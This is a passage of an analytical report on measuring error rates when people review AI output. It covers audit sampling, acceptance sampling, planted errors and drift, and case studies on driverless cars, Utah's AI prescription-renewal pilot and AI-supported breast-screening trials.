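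Driving these distances can reveal only fairly frequent faults. Waymo's 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury-causing crashes in 270 million miles, which implies that human drivers would have had one such crash about every 263,000 miles. A car would have to drive roughly 790,000 miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it does at least as well. The manufacturer must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

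An organisation must also be able to return to an earlier stage. The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions, so it doesn't have to choose between full permission and a complete ban. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled its cars in June and resumed the rides in July, but the repair failed. In November the DMV banned only the kind of driving that had gone wrong.

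### When volume grows faster than accuracy

A process can also do more harm while its error rate falls, if it handles many more cases. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. With 1,000 applications and a 4% rate of harmful approvals, the agency makes 40 of them. With 3,000 applications and a 2% rate, it makes 60, even though it now meets a 3% limit that it used to fail.

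The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The evidence for this in *Flow-by-Flow* is mixed. Researchers who adopted language models increased their output of scientific preprints by between 24% and 89%. If the error rate halved at the same time, mistakes would fall by 38% at the low end of that range and by 5% at the high end. Patent applications in Japan reached 2.7 times the previous month's figure in December 2025, which would mean 35% more mistakes even with half the error rate, but that was a single month.

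The example also assumes that the new applications are as risky as the old ones. If only 1% of the 2,000 extra applications led to a harmful approval, the total would stay at 40. But it assumes that reviewers can keep up with the extra applications, too. If the same staff had a third of the time for each application and the error rate went back to 4%, there would be 120 harmful approvals.

Finally, the example includes only harm. Three times as many applications may also bring three times as many useful medicines, and many people would accept 20 more mistakes for them. *Flow-by-Flow* answers that where errors can be severe or irreversible, the absolute number of serious failures determines what society will tolerate. This argument seems more convincing for rare disasters than for medicines, where rejecting or delaying a good application also causes deaths.

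*Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the workload keeps growing by a fixed percentage. At 30% growth a year, doubling the staff delays it by 2.6 years. The paper proposes limiting how much each verified person may submit and capping reviewers' hours, for example at 100 a week for the whole team. Anyone who wants to exceed the submission limit would have to spend their own time waiting for each extra submission rather than pay a fee, which would hardly deter a rich company. The preprint server arXiv limits each person to two submissions a month.

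The cap protects the quality of each review, but a queue will still grow if demand stays above it. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, the whole design postponed overload by a median of three years. Most of that gain disappeared if applicants learned to get around its measure of submission complexity within about six years. The limits also turn away good work, and waiting is hardest for people with little free time. *Flow-by-Flow* argues, however, that overloaded institutions already ration attention through delays and careless reviews that nobody records. It acknowledges that such limits would be much harder to justify in courts, where access is a right.

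The company with 1,000 contracts controls its own volume, so none of this applies to it. It can run the AI no faster than the clerk can check its output.

### Where the difficult cases go

Narrowing an AI's work can make its results look better by shifting problems onto other people. San Diego's transit agency raised a similar concern when Waymo sought to expand its service. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff approved the expansion, saying that safe driving was a matter for the DMV and that wider policy questions belonged in a separate proceeding.

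Three months later, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes cars that stopped at the water and blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. Stopping is better than driving into a flood, as another Waymo car had done in San Antonio, but it obstructed other drivers, and a count of crashes doesn't include that. The freeway ban could also make passengers' rides longer and more expensive.

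Customers and suppliers can end up doing the work too. If a form saves a clerk 20 hours but takes each of 1,000 suppliers three extra minutes, the suppliers spend 50 hours to save the company 20. Floridi warned in 2011 that people might have to adjust to their machines because nothing else would work.

The best reply is to count the displaced cases and check whether the design still improves overall accuracy. In the contract example it does, because the totals include the 300 contracts the clerk enters by hand. Sending a difficult case to someone who handles it better is an improvement, provided that person has the time. If the company reported only the AI's 98% accuracy on standard contracts, nobody could tell whether overall accuracy had improved.

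Under California's new rules, companies must report how often their driverless cars become immobilised. Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, but this doesn't clear a car that has already stalled in an intersection.

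## Proving to auditors and regulators that the standard is met

Suppose a customer accepts at most 5% wrong contract values in the company's database and asks for proof. The easiest thing to show is the clerk's log of corrections, but nobody can read the final error rate from it. In the earlier release example, the AI got 100 of 1,000 figures wrong, the company released 600 figures unreviewed, and the clerk checked the other 400. The figures end up in three groups:

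| What happened to the figure | Figures | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Released without review | 600 | 12 |
| Clerk accepted it | 327 | 18 |
| Clerk changed it | 73 | 3 |

The log contains only the 73 changes. Of the 33 remaining errors, 30 are in figures that the clerk accepted or never saw.

The log can also make a worsening process look better. If the clerk gets tired and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of changes drops from 73 to 38. A manager might conclude that the AI has improved, although the number of wrong figures has risen from 33 to 68.

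### A blind sample of finished results

To measure the final error rate, the company has to draw a random sample from all finished results, including those it released unreviewed, and have an auditor compare each one with a careful reference answer. The auditor should work blind, finding the value in the contract before seeing the figure in the database or learning whether the clerk checked it. An auditor who sees the figure first can accept the same plausible mistake the clerk did.

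The sample often has to be larger than people expect. If 10 of 300 sampled figures are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 3.3%, but the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5.6%, so it hasn't shown that it meets the 5% limit. With 20 errors in 600 figures, the estimate is the same but the upper bound falls to about 4.8%, which is low enough to show that the limit is met.

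The company learns more by sampling the three groups separately. A plain sample of 300 would include only about 22 of the figures the clerk changed, too few to measure how often the clerk makes correct figures wrong. The company can instead check all 73 changed figures and 100 from each of the other two groups, then weight each group's error rate by its size. If most errors are in the unreviewed figures, the company should raise the cut-off. If most are in the accepted figures, it should improve the review.

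Auditors also have to keep the difficult cases in the sample. Keeping only the parliamentary questions on which all eight of Yorke's set-ups agreed raised the default set-up's measured accuracy by about nine points, although no labels changed. It also removed half of the questions about public lands.

### When the reference answer is wrong

The auditor makes mistakes too. Suppose the process gets the figure wrong on 2% of contracts and the auditor on 3%. If they never err on the same contract, they disagree on 5% of contracts, and the process appears to have a 5% error rate. If the auditor repeats all of the process's errors, they disagree on only 1%. The measured error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 5%. The true error rate of the sampled results can differ from the measured one by as much as the auditor's own error rate, in either direction, so reference answers that are 3%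 wrong can't prove that a process meets a 1% limit.

A common remedy is to have a senior person settle the disagreements. This stops the auditor's mistakes from being counted as errors in the process, but it can't find an amendment that both the process and the auditor missed, because nobody rechecks the cases where they agreed. Reviewing just the disagreements can only lower the measured error rate, so the senior person should also re-examine a random sample of the agreements.

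Some questions have no single right answer. In Yorke's data, an MP asked the prime minister to help women facing violence from their partners, and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders filed the question under law and crime, while three of the eight set-ups chose social welfare. Both choices are defensible, so an auditor can report such cases separately to show how the result changes if they are counted as errors.

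### The factory method and its ceiling

An audit measures errors after the fact. Factories have long used samples to decide whether to release a batch, a method called acceptance sampling. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed much of the theory at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, to control the quality of mass-produced telephone equipment without inspecting every part. In one of their schemes, inspectors check a random sample from each batch. If the sample is good enough, they release the rest unchecked. If not, they check every item and replace the bad ones.

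Suppose the company applies this to batches of 1,000 AI figures. The clerk checks 50 at random. If all 50 are right, the company releases the other 950, and if even one is wrong, the clerk checks the whole batch. When the AI gets a share p of figures wrong, a batch passes with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. If the checks are perfect, errors get out only in the 950 unchecked figures of batches that pass, so on average

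released error rate = 0.95 · p · (1 − p)⁵⁰

The average error rate after checking is highest, at 0.69%, when the AI is wrong about 2% of the time. It falls if the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to miss, and also if the AI is much less accurate, because so many batches fail the sample check that the clerk checks nearly everything. Dodge and Romig called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. It holds however bad the AI is, even if its quality changes from batch to batch.

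But the ceiling depends on perfect checks. The last two columns of the table show results for a checker who catches 80% of errors, first with no false overrides and then with the usual 1%. A false override in the sample also triggers a full check, because the clerk believes the AI was wrong.

| AI errors | Figures checked per batch, perfect checker | Released errors, perfect checker | Catches 80% | Catches 80%, spoils 1% |
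|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 261 | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.81% |
| 1% | 425 | 0.57% | 0.71% | 1.12% |
| 2% | 654 | 0.69% | 1.08% | 1.54% |
| 5% | 927 | 0.37% | 1.49% | 2.18% |
| 10% | 995 | 0.05% | 2.12% | 2.96% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.00% | 4.00% | 4.80% |

An imperfect checker removes the ceiling on the released error rate, which keeps rising as the AI gets worse because a full check now leaves a fifth of the errors in place. Bad batches also pass more often, since the clerk can miss errors in the sample. At an AI error rate of 2%, a batch passes 36% of the time with a perfect checker and 45% with one who catches 80% of errors. In the last column, when the AI's error rate is 0.5%, the scheme results in a higher released error rate than no checks at all.

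The method still works well where checks are close to perfect, such as comparing an exchange rate with a published table. But the limit is an average over many batches and doesn't certify any particular one. Even with perfect checks, a batch in which 5% of the figures are wrong passes about 8% of the time. If the AI's error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the clerk also has more than twice as many figures to check, and a clerk in a hurry catches fewer errors.

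### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An auditor will want to know the catch rate because so much depends on it. The company can estimate it using planted errors, which were described earlier as a way to keep reviewers attentive. If the company plants 50 wrong figures and the clerk finds 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%.

The company can then estimate how many real errors the clerk missed. If the clerk corrected 70 real errors at a catch rate of 80%, there were about 88 in total and the clerk missed about 18. The confidence interval for the number missed is about 8 to 36. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones, as Lijo warns they may be, the estimate is too low. At a true catch rate of 60%, the clerk would have missed about 47.

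Planted errors have to pass through the clerk's queue, so they don't measure errors in figures the company releases unreviewed. They don't measure false overrides either, but an auditor can do that by rechecking the clerk's changes. A blind sample of the figures the clerk accepted is the best test of the estimate, because it contains real errors.

### Drift and updates

An audit measures the process as it was when the company drew the sample. The contracts, the AI or the clerk may change after that, and monthly samples detect the change slowly. Suppose the company audits 100 results a month and investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors. If the true error rate is 3%, the company gets a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles to 6%, the chance of an alarm is 39% a month, so the company takes about two and a half months on average to notice.

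The AI sometimes changes without the company knowing, because many providers offer a model under a general name that can later point to a newer version. Yorke used such a name for the parliamentary questions, then repeated the default set-up five times about five months later. With identical settings, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once in those five runs. Because the model behind the name may have changed in the meantime, Yorke couldn't separate the effects of the different set-ups from those of time. A company that needs stable evidence should use a dated version if the provider offers one, and record which version produced each result.

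When the company updates the AI deliberately, it can run the old and new versions on the same contracts and check only the answers that differ. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers change, 25 from wrong to right, 10 from right to wrong and 5 from one wrong answer to another. The update has then raised the AI's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the auditor had to judge only 40 contracts to establish this. But this tests only the AI, and the clerk may never have seen errors like the 10 new ones, so the company also needs a fresh sample of finished results.

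### What the rules judge

Companies that must satisfy a regulator also need to know whether the rules apply to the AI or to the whole process. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates the AI. Article 15 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes noticing anomalies, being aware of automation bias and overriding the output. Neither article specifies what share of the AI's errors overseers must catch, or limits the final error rate of the AI and overseers together.

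Yorke notes that providers assess their own systems for many high-risk uses. The organisation using the system must give its overseers training, authority and support. The Act's broader duties might lead a careful provider to measure the final error rate. But a provider could also declare 90% accuracy, supply a working override and never learn how many errors people catch with it.

These articles don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For high-risk AI built into products, the law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August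 2028.

Medical-device regulators have come closer to judging the whole process. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published ten guiding principles for devices that use machine learning. The seventh is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team, rather than the model alone, where a person works with the model. The tenth is to monitor models after release and manage the risks of retraining them. The principles set no binding limits, so a manufacturer still has to decide what counts as good enough. The most direct way to follow the seventh principle is to run a trial of the whole process, as in breast screening (the subject of the next section).

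British government guidance on testing AI also covers results. According to Yorke, its example threshold is that reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. It also recommends testing whether the system hands cases to people when it should and whether non-technical users can recognise its errors. An organisation that copied the 80% threshold could meet its own standard with almost one output in five unacceptable.

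### Utah's staged removal of human review

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Patients answer its questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. It may renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, may not change the dose, and must pass complicated cases to a physician. The state waived some of its rules for the pilot in return for a plan to reduce human review in stages. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages:

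| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. This prevents a good record on common blood-pressure pills from counting as evidence for a riskier group of drugs. The later stages are less settled. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in stage 2, but the agreement requires a review of all of them. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every refill, according to AP's *Is AI ready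 to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Reviewing 250 renewals is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, there is a 78% chance that 250 renewals include no such case. Another 1,000 renewals would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but in stage 2 the physician reviews renewals after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. In stage 3, a 10% sample would miss nine out of ten harmful renewals.

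A bigger weakness is that the agreement measures success by how often physicians agree with the AI. A physician who approved everything without reading it would match the AI every time, and this would count as evidence that the AI no longer needs a physician. A fairer test would have physicians decide on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation, and would include planted cases that they should refuse.

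The results from the first five months depend on the counting rule. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the figure to 97%. This is the one-sided second look described above, because nobody reviewed the approved renewals again. If each physician independently objected to 80% of unsafe renewals, a single review would wrongly count 20% of them as appropriate, and accepting either physician's approval would raise that share to 36%.

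The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about an allergy, the physicians might not know about it either. The state has started an independent review, which could address the problem of the physicians' employment by the company, but the new reviewers would need to go back to patients or their records to find information the AI missed.

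The same data may soon describe an outdated system. Physicians considered the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it had declined on clinical grounds, and a co-founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily, but it would also change which renewals get approved, so the 91% measured on the old version would no longer apply. The original review schedule is based on the number of patients, not the version of the AI, so a tuned system could advance partly on the old version's results unless the office requires new tests.

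The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It described the disagreements between the AI and physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring about obvious failures, but a count of reported incidents, like the clerk's log, leaves out whatever nobody noticed. For example, a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse on a renewed drug may not connect the two.

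### Whether required oversight legitimises bad systems

In a letter, Utah's medical licensing board said it had learned of the pilot only after the pilot started, and asked the state to suspend it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, replying that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care".

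The researcher Ben Green attacked this kind of reasoning in a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some of the policies forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. The first of Green's two objections is that people can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. For example, police officers in London judged a face-recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead.

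The second objection builds on the first. If reviewers can't correct a bad system, requiring human review makes people more willing to accept the system without making it safe. It also moves the blame from the officials who chose the system to front-line staff with little power over it. Green's example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which knew that a tool for predicting reoffending might be wrong or biased but allowed judges to use it in sentencing, partly because they could disregard it. Green argues that an algorithm too inaccurate to use without frequent overrides should be improved or abandoned. Green would also require an agency to show, before adopting any algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and would let the public review the agency's case.

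The practice Green criticised is still common. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current American policy on AI in government.

One reply is that human review sometimes improves accuracy a great deal. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system called MIDAS that accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when one did. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. The example also supports Green, because a process in which 44 of every 100 accusations are false should not be running. After a lawsuit, Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud decision, but that alone doesn't guarantee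 an acceptable error rate.

Crootof and colleagues mainly reply that accuracy is only one reason to involve people. They list nine roles, including explaining a decision, respecting the dignity of those it affects, slowing the process down, taking over in an emergency and being accountable. A person refused a benefit may reasonably want an official to hear them out, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. An error count would not measure the value of that hearing. Lawmakers should therefore say which role they want the person to fill, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the person is filling it.

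This answers part of Green's objection. If a law requires human review for the sake of dignity, the requirement doesn't depend on what share of errors the reviewer catches. But when an agency defends an inaccurate system by pointing to its reviewers, it is making a claim about accuracy and should support it with a measured final error rate.

Holding people accountable can also go wrong when they can't control the outcome. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. A confusing new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that many failures are beyond the reviewer's control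 and that the law should avoid making reviewers scapegoats.

In Utah's pilot, every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, and the office says on its FAQ page that these physicians are responsible for what the AI does and that their licensing standards are unchanged. Yet in the original agreement, the state promised not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it makes the name a weaker guarantee than it appears. Patients can still sue, and the office says companies must carry insurance that covers AI-related harm or insure themselves. That puts more of the responsibility on the company, which can change the AI.

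People can also provide a route of appeal, which corrects errors and treats those affected with respect. In Utah, patients may ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists may send a doubtful renewal back to one. But appeals correct only some errors. If 30 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a third of the people affected appeal and 80% of those succeed, 22 wrong decisions remain. People rarely appeal mistakes in their favour, such as the renewal of a drug they want but should no longer take. They also have to know there is something to appeal. MIDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, and when no answer came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

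## Breast screening, tested as a whole process

In breast screening, clinics take X-rays called mammograms of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram. If either suspects cancer, a panel or a third reader usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Screening programmes know how many women they recall, how many of those have cancer, and how many other women are diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of these later diagnoses, called interval cancers, were already visible on the mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Together, these figures measure the performance of the human process, which a hybrid process must match.

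Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a process that cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the share of women recalled.

### One reader for most women

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. Half, chosen at random, had the usual two readers. For the other half, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. About 90% of these scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which is consistent with the 44% reduction in reading work that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

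Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
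| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI process was non-inferior on interval cancers, with a margin of 20% above the usual rate. The observed rate was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The process passed because the upper end of the interval is just under 1.20, but it would have failed with a 15% margin.

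The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, and if the two processes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Lund University's announcement has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title, which is true of the count, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly calls the fall nonsignificant. The data are also compatible with an 18% rise, or about one more interval cancer for every 3,200 women. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% less reading is a value judgement, which the researchers made when they chose the margin.

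The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was statistically significant, but higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean that more patients benefit. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that most of the difference consists of cancers that were also present in the second group but went undetected, and that would either appear at a later screening or never cause symptoms. Finding the first kind sooner may save lives, while finding the second kind, called overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment but raises sensitivity just as much. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI measured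 neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also tested AI sorting of scans and AI marking of suspicious areas together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the extra detection. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

### Scans that nobody reads

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, let the AI clear some scans by itself, whereas in MASAI a radiologist looked at every scan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports AITIC's results for 31,301 women, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives more detail. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 7 or less counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help.

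Every woman's scan went through both this process and the usual one. This paired design is more precise than MASAI's because both processes are tested on the same cancers, and only the cases on which they differ affect the comparison. AITIC could therefore show a clear difference in detection with fewer than a third as many women. But a woman gets treatment if either process finds her cancer, so a cancer that only the usual process found never had the chance to become an interval cancer. Unlike MASAI, in which each woman went through just one process, AITIC can't show what would have happened to such women if the AI process had been the only one.

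| Measure | Two readers without AI | AI process | Change | Non-inferior with a 5% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% | (not applicable) |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% | Yes, and better |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% | No |

The same process thus passed one standard and failed another. It failed the non-inferiority test because recalls rose by more than the 5% margin, not because the trial was too small to be sure. The confidence interval for the rise runs from 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above the margin.

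Whether the failure matters depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed cancer against a needless recall. The AI process recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so it caused about 6.4 needless recalls for each extra cancer. The usual process causes about 6.6 for each cancer it finds. A programme that accepts that ratio has little reason to reject the extra recalls, unless it lacks staff for the follow-up tests. However, the extra cancers may be less important, because the AI process found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, but only 10.1% more invasive cancers.

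Of the 252 cancers that either process found, the AI process missed 24 and the usual one missed 54. Only 11 of those 24 were in scans released without human reading; the other 13 were in scans read by two radiologists working with the AI. Eleven known cancers among 19,917 released scans is about one in 1,800, but the true rate may be higher because the count excludes cancers that both processes missed. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 misses with 54, which makes the company's product look better by leaving out the other 13. According to the same page, neither the product's American clearance nor its European certificate covers release without human reading.

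The results also varied with the type of scan. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, both stayed about the same while reading work fell by 65.5%. A clinic that released only tomosynthesis scans might avoid the extra recalls, but nine of the 11 cancers in unread scans were in tomosynthesis scans.

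In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report adding AI to two human readers for 15,356 German women. They say MASAI used the same version of the software. The AI found 10 cancers that both human readers had missed. Nine of these were invasive, all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that people found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The numbers are small, but a count of cancers is not enough to compare two processes, because some cancers are more aggressive than others. The study had no follow-up that would have revealed cancers missed by all three readers, so their number is unknown.

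### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

PRAIM covered far more women than either trial but did not assign them at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,818 PRAIM screenings at 12 German sites, where radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

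The AI tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal, and radiologists could see the tags in their work lists before choosing which software to use. Many read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four pictures at once, and because colleagues who used different software couldn't easily see each other's notes. As a result, easier scans tended to end up in the AI group, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading.

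The researchers changed their analysis to deal with this. For each scan, they estimated how likely its readers were to use the AI, based on who the readers were and how the AI had tagged the scan. They gave the most weight to scans whose readers were about as likely to use the AI as not.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
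| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The study's margin for recalls was 10%, so the AI process passes only with the weights. The weights are probably an improvement on the raw figures. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a made-up treatment that could have no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way, so the check could not rule out a moderate bias. Weighting also corrects only for the influences the researchers included. If radiologists avoided the AI for scans that looked difficult in ways the tag did not capture, some bias remains.

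PRAIM gives better evidence about the part of the process that Vara calls the safety net. The radiologist first judges the scan without help. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI rates the scan as highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and prompts a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of these recalled women had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women. Because the alert comes after the first judgement, the risk of automation bias is lower. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected had marked a cancer.

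### Saving the second reading

In France, a second radiologist rereads only the mammograms that the first one judged normal or benign. A French study tested whether an AI could decide which of these need rereading. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports that the AI rated 76.6% of 55,589 such mammograms as low-risk. In total, 183 extra recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, and only one of the 12 women was in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes the recalls to the AI, but human second readers probably made them, because MedPath lists the mammograms as dating from 2015 to 2019 and already having a second reading.

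Rereading only the other scans would have avoided about 77% of second readings and missed one of 12 cancers. With so few cancers, the true share missed could be from near zero to 38%.

Researchers in Norway studied whether radiologists could leave low-risk scans unread. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that, on 30,724 past tomosynthesis scans, this would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Such studies show the cancers a process would miss more reliably than the extra cancers it would find, because when the AI flags a woman whom nobody recalled at the time, there are no further tests to show whether she had a cancer that doctors could have found then.

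They can also go wrong by leaving out a human step. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated from British records that using Google's AI as the second reader would raise detection by 17.7% or more. They counted cancers that either reader had flagged before arbitration, in which a further reader or panel settles doubtful cases. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had 22 readers working in pairs arbitrate for two London centres, with the same version of the AI as second reader. Almost the whole gain disappeared, with the process finding 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers.

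The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the women who later developed interval cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still due to be recalled. The pairs also removed roughly 3,900 false alarms, about 33 for every cancer they missed, so they were not simply careless. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the overruled cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, and had marked the cancer and nothing else in 24.

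The process still met its standard of non-inferiority to two human readers on both sensitivity and specificity, with a 5% margin. It took about 40% less reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Arbitrations rose by 53%, so the saving would be smaller at a centre short of arbitrators.

### One AI, many processes

In a Scottish study called GEMINI, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 ways of using the same AI on the same 10,889 women. Three of them show how much depends on the arrangement:

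| How the clinic uses the AI | Cancers found (usual process: 106) | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 105 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Rereads everything after two human readers | 117 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second reader when it and the first see nothing, and also rereads everything | 117 | −0.8% | up to −31% |

Only the second arrangement ran live. The researchers simulated the others, which assumes that readers would behave the same with an AI partner.

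Averages over different arrangements mean little for the same reason. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled three trials and found 13% more cancers detected, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. It advised against using the pooled figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

GEMINI's results also leave out many women. The AI couldn't process roughly a tenth of the scans it received, for reasons such as breast implants, and an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching it. These women still need two human readers, so the savings across a whole clinic would be smaller.

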